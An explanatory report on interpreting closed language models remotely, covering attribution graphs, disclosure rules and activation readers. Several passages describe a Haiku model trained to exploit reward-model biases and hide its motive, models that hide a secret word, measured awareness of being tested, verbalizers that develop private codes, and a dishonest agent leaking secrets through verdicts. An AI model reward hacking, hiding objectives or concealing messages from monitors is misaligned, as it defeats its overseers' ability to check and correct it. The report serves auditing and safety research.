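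Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. A pruning program estimates how much each node affects the output through all paths and removes those with the least effect. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. A researcher then reads example texts that activate each remaining feature and groups features with the same role. The Dallas graph reduces to a few such groups, in which "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

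The graph describes the replacement model, so what it implies about Haiku is a hypothesis until someone tests it on Haiku itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened but the "say a capital" features barely changed. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku produced "Sacramento".

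### How often a graph helps, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, they say, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting testing. Anthropic says the analysis takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. The published cases are successes, which Lindsey and colleagues call a biased sample.

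Many of the failures come from holding attention fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the letter B reaching the output, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. For a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were uninterpretable error terms.

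Researchers have also found things they did not expect by reading graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of that line. They found similar planning features in about half of the poems they examined. A remote job could have returned that proportion, but only if someone had already thought to look for planned words at the line break.

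### Merging graphs over many prompts

A job could build graphs for 1,000 prompts and return the share in which each edge survives pruning. These frequencies show which connections recur, but not which ones occur together. Suppose the edges from A to B and from B to C each appear in half of the graphs. The path from A through B to C could then appear in anywhere from none to half of them. The job can count a particular path if the researcher names it in advance, but there are far too many possible paths to return a count for every one.

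Merging also loses information about position and sign. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that a search that makes one decision per edge for all tokens cannot detect whether different prompts use the edge at different positions, and that positive and negative scores can cancel when summed over positions. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) merges graphs for different phrasings of the same fact by tracking features and ignoring their positions. It discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings, so it would lose a feature with a real but context-dependent effect.

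Ameisen and colleagues tried averaging the strength of connections. The fixed weight between two features is a poor guide on its own, because features that never fire together can still have a large weight between them. They therefore multiplied it by a statistic from real text:

average influence of s on t = weight from s to t × average of (activation of s when t fires, and 0 otherwise)

This formula removes many meaningless connections but handles inhibition badly. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. If a "known name" feature always silenced a "can't answer" feature, the two would never fire together, so the average influence between them would be zero and the formula would miss the connection. The formula also leaves out influence that passes through attention.

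Pruning settings also affect which edges remain in a graph. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned each prompt's graph in nine deliberately different ways and measured the overlap between the results. For a small Gemma model, two versions of the same graph shared on average about a third of the edges found in either. Parekh's edge frequencies count how often an edge appears across these versions, so they measure robustness to the researcher's settings on one prompt, not whether the edge recurs across prompts. A remote job could calculate both frequencies.

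In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report the most informative test of merging circuits from single prompts. They scored the parts of a model separately on each of 1,000 prompts per task, kept the top 10 per cent for each prompt, and built a merged circuit from the parts that appeared for at least half of the prompts. The merged circuit covered a median of 88.6 per cent of each prompt's own circuit when the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were single neurons. The stable circuits were not specific to their tasks, since removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own.

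Sparse features behaved much like neurons. On the indirect-object task in Gemma, 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits, yet removing all of them left the model's accuracy at 100 per cent. Removing each prompt's own top features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that choose the name differ from prompt to prompt. A merged graph would therefore have shown the template but not how the model chooses the name, which is what the researchers wanted to explain.

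Transcoders and autoencoders often split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that fired on all of them. A release check that suppressed rare edges could hide a common mechanism if it were spread over many edges that each appear in only a few graphs. Some concepts do have features that recur across prompts, however. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) pooled graphs from 100 prompts for each concept, such as toxicity, and found that the features most predictive of a probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as random features.

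Counting groups of features avoids some of the splitting. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to group features in graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, for 97 of the questions, and suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer. Both results are summaries, but earlier researchers got the idea of looking for an intermediate place by reading individual graphs.

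### Single incidents

Some analyses have to explain a single surprising answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of Haiku deliberately trained to give answers that fit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it did not belong. When asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model replied "Chocolate".

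In the graph, features representing the reward models' biases contributed only weakly to the answer, although they were the obvious explanation for it. More of the push towards "chocolate" came from features for ordinary recipe topics, such as herbs. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had also created a direct tendency to mention chocolate whenever recipes came up. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so their weak contribution mattered too.

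A remote job could measure the average strength of both paths over 1,000 recipe questions. That would describe the model's usual behaviour, but the soup answer might be unusual. The researcher could instead average over 1,000 variations of the soup question. This works if the variations keep whatever caused the answer. If the answer depended on an odd detail, such as a typing error or a phrase 20 pages earlier in a conversation, the variations might remove it.

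### Token-by-token readouts and attention maps

A simpler way to study one run is the logit lens. It applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher might see "Texas" score highest halfway through the model and "Austin" near the end. The results can mislead in early layers, which may represent information in a form that doesn't suit the final conversion. The later tuned lens corrects for this by training a small transformation for each layer.

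A full readout is a table with a row for each layer and a column for each token. With 80 layers and a 20-token prompt, listing the top word in each cell takes about 27,000 bits and reveals the number of layers. A job can instead return the share of prompts on which the right answer is the top word by each tenth of the model's depth. This shows roughly when answers form, but it cannot show an unexpected word, such as the name of a third city, that appears briefly on one prompt.

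Software for this kind of work is improving quickly. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) presents interp-engine, which runs circuit tracing and other interactive tools on Neuronpedia, a public website for studying open models. Interp-engine can read and change values at 34 kinds of location inside a model, at close to normal serving speed. A provider could run similar software on a closed model, but much of the software's benefit comes from letting people look at individual runs.

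Attention maps show how much weight a head gives to each earlier token. They were easy to average for the indirect-object circuit because the sentences came from templates. In ordinary text, averages mainly capture patterns that depend on position, such as always attending to the previous token. For example, Li and Subramani found a head in a small Llama model that gave 7.9 times as much attention to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt.

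Individual attention maps are also weaker evidence than they look. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention patterns can often mislead and that single heads serve several purposes.

### Reading the weights

Some researchers study a model's weights directly, without running any prompts. For an attention head, they combine the weights into two matrices. The query-key matrix determines where the head attends. If xᵢ is the residual stream at the current token and xⱼ is the one at an earlier token, then

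attention score = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

The model converts the scores for all the earlier tokens, and the current one, into weights that add up to 1. The output-value matrix determines what the head writes once it attends to a token:

contribution from token j = attention weight × W_OV xⱼ

Researchers can multiply the model's input vectors for tokens by an attention head's output-value matrix, then by the matrix that converts the result into token scores. This produces a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary, with 10 billion entries for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The table covers only the head's direct effect, since in a deep model other layers change the residual stream before and after the head.

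To test whether the head's direct effect is mainly to copy, the job could report the share of tokens whose own score rises when the head attends to them. A result of 97 per cent would be strong evidence of copying, because a random matrix would give about 50. Another measure uses the matrix's eigenvalues, since a positive one corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one small single-layer model copy. The two measures can disagree, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues may still lower some tokens' own scores.

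Researchers read the largest entries in such tables and found a mistake that no copying score could have revealed. A head in a single-layer model can learn to make "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". The head attends to "keep" in both phrases, and its output depends only on that word, so it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Once someone notices this, a job can count similar mistakes using a list of phrases. But scores cannot establish that a head has no other unexpected effects, because each score tests only for an effect someone thought of.

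Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simpler pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a direction that the matrix reads, each u is the direction it writes in response, and σ is the strength of the connection. Researchers can convert a direction into a list of tokens and look for a theme. A 2022 post, cited in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), called these directions "highly interpretable". For a head of width 128 in a residual stream of width 8,192, the output-value matrix has at most 128 of these connections, which together reproduce it exactly. The strengths alone are 128 numbers that show whether a few directions dominate, but their count reveals the width of the head.

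Parameter decomposition also considers how the model uses its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into many pieces, each the product of two vectors. They trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few on any input. To check that the others are unnecessary, the training program removes them in the combinations most likely to damage the output. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, some pieces span several attention heads, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

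A closed model is much larger, so nobody knows how well the method would work on one. If it worked, a job could return the average number of pieces needed per token and the error under the most damaging removals. It could also apply an edit and report how the model's behaviour changed. The researcher would still need a description of each piece to know which one to edit. The pieces cannot leave, because together they add up to the model's weights.

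An aggregate-only rule does not cover these scores, since none of them summarises examples. A provider would need a separate rule for weights, perhaps a list of approved scores with a limit on how many numbers each may return. Researchers also could not be allowed to choose the scores freely, because subtracting one sum of weights from another can reveal a single weight, just as two means can reveal an activation.

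### What Anthropic has released from a closed model

Anthropic itself has published much more than summary statistics, including interactive attribution graphs for individual prompts on Haiku, lists of text that activates particular features, and the results of suppressing features on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also describe the competing mechanisms behind a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, although one might have expected a provider to keep those mechanisms secret.

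Ameisen and colleagues leave out some details about Haiku. In a gallery of sample features, they number the layers of the 18-layer research model but label Haiku's only "first layer", "mid-layer" and "final layer". The example texts come from public datasets, so they expose neither users' conversations nor Anthropic's training data. In May 2025 Anthropic also released tools for making the graphs, but only for models with public weights, so outsiders can learn the method but cannot apply it to Haiku. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work in a joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues.

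These releases show that at least one provider considers some per-example outputs safe to publish, but not that it would accept an outsider's requests. Anthropic chose the prompts, saw the results first and could drop anything sensitive. An outsider might choose prompts that expose a weakness, or request many graphs to map the model's features.

### A rule that allows a few examples

A provider could keep the aggregate-only rule as the default and let each project receive a small number of reviewed examples. These need not contain much information. Suppose a graph has 55 nodes, each a feature from a dictionary of 30 million. Identifying the features takes about 1,400 bits, and the strengths of all 1,485 possible connections take about 24,000 bits at 16 bits each. If the researcher supplied 100,000 numbered passages, listing the top 20 for every feature would add 15,000 bits. The total of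 about 40,000 bits is less than a third of the size of a single mean activation in a model of width 8,192, and an aggregate-only rule would allow that mean to be released.

The provider could reduce the risk further by replacing layer numbers with broad labels, as Anthropic did, and by giving features different code names in each project. It would still have to check what each graph reveals about safety measures.

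Ten graphs may be enough to find something new if software chooses them well. Patel and colleagues built graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten. Two were worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, which suggests the model was already preparing to name a river. A researcher who received that graph could write 1,000 similar sentences and request the share in which river features are active early, a result the ordinary rule would allow.

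If the provider reviews each example before release, it can refuse the embarrassing ones. To limit this, the researcher and provider could agree before the job runs on how to select examples, such as taking the ten prompts that score highest on a fixed measure or ten drawn at random. The provider could still withhold graphs, but it would have to tell readers how many it withheld and give a general reason for each.

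## Letting software read the examples inside the boundary

A provider could have an AI system read the examples on the provider's own machines and release only the conclusion. For the truth probe, a language model could read the 30 misclassified statements, find that most contain "not", and return the word "negation". Any capable language model can do this because the statements are ordinary text, whereas activations are lists of numbers that take special tools to read.

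### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into a short text and back again. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes an activation and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

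FVE = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text before each activation, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help the reconstructor. After this step, the versions for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

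The explanations can suggest ideas nobody had thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Its explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses. They found it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same idea.

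Software can also turn many explanations into one statistic. To measure unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated an explanation for each token, and had a grading model look for signs that the model under study recognised a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation was flagged. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. The transcripts, explanations and individual grades could stay on the provider's machines, with only the final percentages released.

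These rates are useful for comparisons but not as absolute measures. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of explanations, with independent errors, it would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts. The grader actually flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Someone who read those two found that both were about designing evaluations, which a remote researcher would not have learned from the 4 per cent rate alone.

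Anthropic also tested the method on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the biases of reward models. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and under 3 per cent without it. The autoencoder clearly helped, but an agent that fails at least 85 per cent of the time can't show that a model has no hidden motive.

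### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a researcher's specific questions about an activation, but not always well. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that some answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently made up details when the researchers pressed for them.

Restricting an oracle's answers to a fixed list helps a lot. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used models that each hint at one secret word but never write it. The oracle saw only activations and had to name the word. It either answered freely or scored each of 20 candidate words, and the highest-scoring word became its answer.

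| Model under study | Correct in free text | Correct with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Most wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates. The oracles often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password" instead, even when the activations favoured the right candidate. Allowing only answers from a fixed list can therefore improve accuracy as well as limit what leaves the boundary. But an auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list, and Torrielli and colleagues consider this the most important case for auditing.

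A job should not rely on the oracle's stated confidence, because the Gemma-2-9B oracle gave "100" almost every time. Agreement between repeated answers is a better guide to whether an answer is correct. In a similar test in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) kept an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised precision from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent but left answers for just 19.4 per cent of the items.

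Yes-or-no questions can mislead too. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle's accuracy was 50 per cent, but its AUROC was 0.83, because "Yes" still received a relatively higher score when it was correct. The order of the options may also matter. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore asks whether a model is in "evaluation or deployment", repeats the question with the two options reversed, and averages the results.

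### Looking up similar activations

HARP, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) present in *Retrieval is Enough*, doesn't train a reader. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 public documents, each with the surrounding text. To interpret a new activation, an ordinary language model works through a loop:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the new one and reads their texts.
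2. It guesses a common theme, such as music.
3. It averages the relevant activations to get a direction for that theme.
4. It removes this direction from the new activation and searches again for another theme.

In a secret-word test that also accepted closely related words, HARP scored 73 per cent, compared with 80 for an activation oracle and 51 for a sparse autoencoder. On detecting a named concept among closely related texts, HARP had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.756 for the oracle. HARP did badly on summaries of US legislation until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to the database, whereas a trained reader would have needed retraining. HARP can miss concepts that a few linear directions do not capture, and it takes several steps to answer each question.

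HARP also records its searches and reasoning so that a person can check them. Under an aggregate-only rule, this record has to stay inside, along with the stored activations and the directions. But if the researcher supplied the documents, the provider could release only the ID numbers of the nearest passages, as it could for a sparse feature. The researcher could then look up those passages and judge whether "music" was a fair description.

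### Agents that run the whole investigation

An agent can also plan experiments, write the code and revise its ideas. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 circuits in small models trained to follow known programs. For example, one model calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One component marks each "x" and another averages the marks.

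The agent observed the activity of each of the 163 components, proposed a role for it and tested the proposal by changing activations. It then wrote a description of each component and chose one of five labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator".

| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Description score | Correct account of the task | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
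| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An outsider who received only the labels, which come from a short list, would think Qwen was nearly as good as the other models, but its descriptions were much worse. Choosing the right label is also easier than it looks, since always picking the most common one would be right 44 per cent of the time.

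The stronger models usually proposed sensible roles. Their failures more often came later, from incomplete tests, code errors or unresolved questions. A job should therefore return the share of tests that ran successfully along with the verdict. The circuits were small, averaging about two components, but Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, where Claude explained eight of ten components correctly.

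In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use one agent to find features and another to explain them. The explaining agent writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises its explanation after seeing the results. In one case, it changed its explanation from "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology" to informal French phrasing in that context.

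A revised explanation ranked above the original for 64 to 83 per cent of features, depending on the language model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature had up to four revisions, and if all five explanations were equally good, a revision would rank first 80 per cent of the time. The agent also improved its explanations using the same seven measures that the researchers used to rank them. A fairer test would compare one final revision with the original on new prompts.

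The agent that finds features compares their activity across groups of prompts, such as those in Spanish and those in other languages. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2 to 4 per cent of them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando supply example prompts as evidence for each feature. If those prompts could not leave the boundary, the researcher would have to trust the screening or test each surviving feature by counting where it fires.

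### Does the description come from the activation?

Software reading an activation could describe it convincingly by working out the original text and then drawing on its own knowledge. A researcher who wrote the prompts would learn nothing from such a description. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions such as which currency a named country uses. LIT, an early form of activation oracle, averaged 64 per cent with activations from Llama, and Llama scored the same when it received only the text and the question.

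They then trained a model on biographies of invented people. LIT and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into an ordinary prompt, both scored zero on questions about these people's attributes. In another experiment, they trained the reader, but not the model under study, on these facts. LIT should then have failed if its answers came only from the model's activations. It answered 12 to 45 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so the lowest score could be guesswork, but the highest suggests that the answers came from the reader's own training.

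The secret-word results are the best reply to this criticism. The word appears nowhere in the text, and without activations no method could pick it from 20 candidates more than 5 per cent of the time. The oracles were right at least 53 per cent of the time, so they must get information from the activations. The secret words were ordinary ones that the oracles had already learned, which probably explains why the oracles did better than the readers asked about invented attributes.

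In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that Qwen3-8B was better at identifying a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's historical period from the autoencoder's explanations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. For properties like these, a researcher with the prompts and a strong language model may not need the activations.

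Questions about why a model acted as it did are harder. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After the early stages, neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a linear probe could detect information about a hint in an activation, but three kinds of reader failed to turn that information into useful text. The readers also gave largely different descriptions of the same activation. When researchers know the question in advance, a probe may be the better tool.

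Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* reports an example from a small Qwen model, in which researchers started one autoencoder on deliberately false descriptions of the text. After training, it reconstructed activations with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal autoencoder, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. For Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 24 per cent of claims about details.

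Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which a language model checked the explanations against the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited the growth of false claims by changing the training goal so that an explanation has to describe a range of possible activations.

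A remote researcher can measure how much the activations contribute by having the job run the same judging model three times: with explanations of the real activations, with explanations of activations from unrelated prompts, and with only the original text. If the scores are 80, 50 and 79 per cent, the explanations contain information, but almost none beyond what the text provides.

### Three bits or a paragraph

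Each explanation is designed as a compressed copy of an activation, so anyone with the reconstructor could recover much of the activation from it. This is true even though an explanation of 500 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can contain at most about 8,300 bits, compared with about 131,000 for the activation. Explanations also sometimes quote the input text word for word, which matters if that text is a user's conversation. A provider should therefore treat each explanation as a per-example output and keep the reconstructor inside the boundary.

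The wording could also hide information. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports an artificial test in which verbalizers and reconstructors developed private codes, using false statements that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude's autoencoders, since paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely reduced the FVE. A provider that releases free text could have a separate model paraphrase it first.

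A fixed list of answers is much easier to control. Suppose a language model reads the probe's 30 errors and must choose one main cause:

- negation
- numbers
- places that share a name
- outdated facts
- wrong labels
- the code reading the wrong token
- no common pattern
- a pattern not on this list

The verdict contains log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Because it summarises 30 examples, it could pass an aggregate-only rule. A separate verdict for each error would take 90 bits and break the rule. Reporting the number of errors in each category would take about 23 bits, though a release check might hide the small counts.

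If the verdict is "negation", the researcher can test it by requesting the probe's accuracy on negated statements, so a wrong verdict wastes one job but need not mislead anyone. "No common pattern" is harder to test, because the researcher has nothing specific to ask about. "A pattern not on this list" shows that the list is incomplete. The provider could then review a label of a few words describing the pattern and decide whether to release it. The researcher could thus learn about an unexpected pattern without seeing the examples.

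Limiting each verdict to three bits protects the weights very well, because copying a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take more than five trillion verdicts. Small secrets are less safe. A dishonest agent could reveal a model's number of layers, if it is at most 128, in three verdicts. The provider therefore needs to approve the agent's instructions as well as the list of answers, and to limit how many verdicts each project receives.

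### Who has to trust whom

In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues proposed using capable AI models as trusted intermediaries for problems too complex for cryptography. For example, two companies could show their secret plans to a model whose only output is whether the plans overlap. The proposal restricts the model's inputs and outputs, controls where information can flow, and requires the model to keep no memory of the job. These restrictions can protect secrets, but both sides must still trust the model's judgement without mathematical proof.

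The provider must trust the agent not to leak anything, and the researcher must trust its conclusion without seeing the evidence. If the provider built the agent, then the agent's builder has an interest in the result. The agent might also be less likely to recognise a fault it shares with the model under study.

Researchers could supply their own agent, built on an open model, and use attestation to confirm that it ran unchanged. This works for reading text, planning experiments and running HARP, but not for a ready-made activation reader, because each model represents information in its own coordinates. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral reader on Llama's activations, its accuracy on the currency questions was zero, compared with 79 per cent for a Llama reader. Researchers would therefore have to submit training code and let the provider run it next to the closed model. For the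 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

A reader that starts as a copy of the closed model may also inherit its blind spots. *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform* reports that oracles built from a model with an unusual habit rarely identified that habit. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on the activations of a model with a secret word can make the oracle worse at detecting that word. A version of the model from before the problem arose might be a better starting point, but the provider may not have one. A reader built from the affected model can still be useful, since Anthropic's autoencoder started from the misaligned version of Haiku and helped reveal that model's motive.

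Planted cases with known answers can measure how often an agent is right. The provider could fine-tune copies of the closed model to hide facts that the researcher has chosen, and mix them with unaltered copies. The resulting error rates can even correct a summary. Suppose the agent flags 80 per cent of planted cases, 5 per cent of clean ones and 26 per cent of real ones. Then

true rate ≈ (0.26 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.28

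This assumes that real cases are as easy to detect as planted ones, which is doubtful if the training used to plant them left obvious traces. Small tests are also imprecise. An agent that finds 18 of 20 planted facts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent.

A person could also inspect a random sample of verdicts, drawn by a rule agreed in advance, under the provider's supervision and without taking anything out. If they find no mistakes in 59 verdicts, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. Rare verdicts need a separate sample, because a random sample of 59 may contain none of them.

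Inspectors can easily check whether a verdict about text is right, but they can't see whether an explanation matches an activation. Two of Anthropic's researchers read 186 explanations and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent of them. This shows that the grader understood the explanations but doesn't show that they were true. To check the explanations themselves, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 towards and away from representing its situation as a test. The model's measured awareness of being tested rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations. A remote job could run the same experiment and release only the rates.
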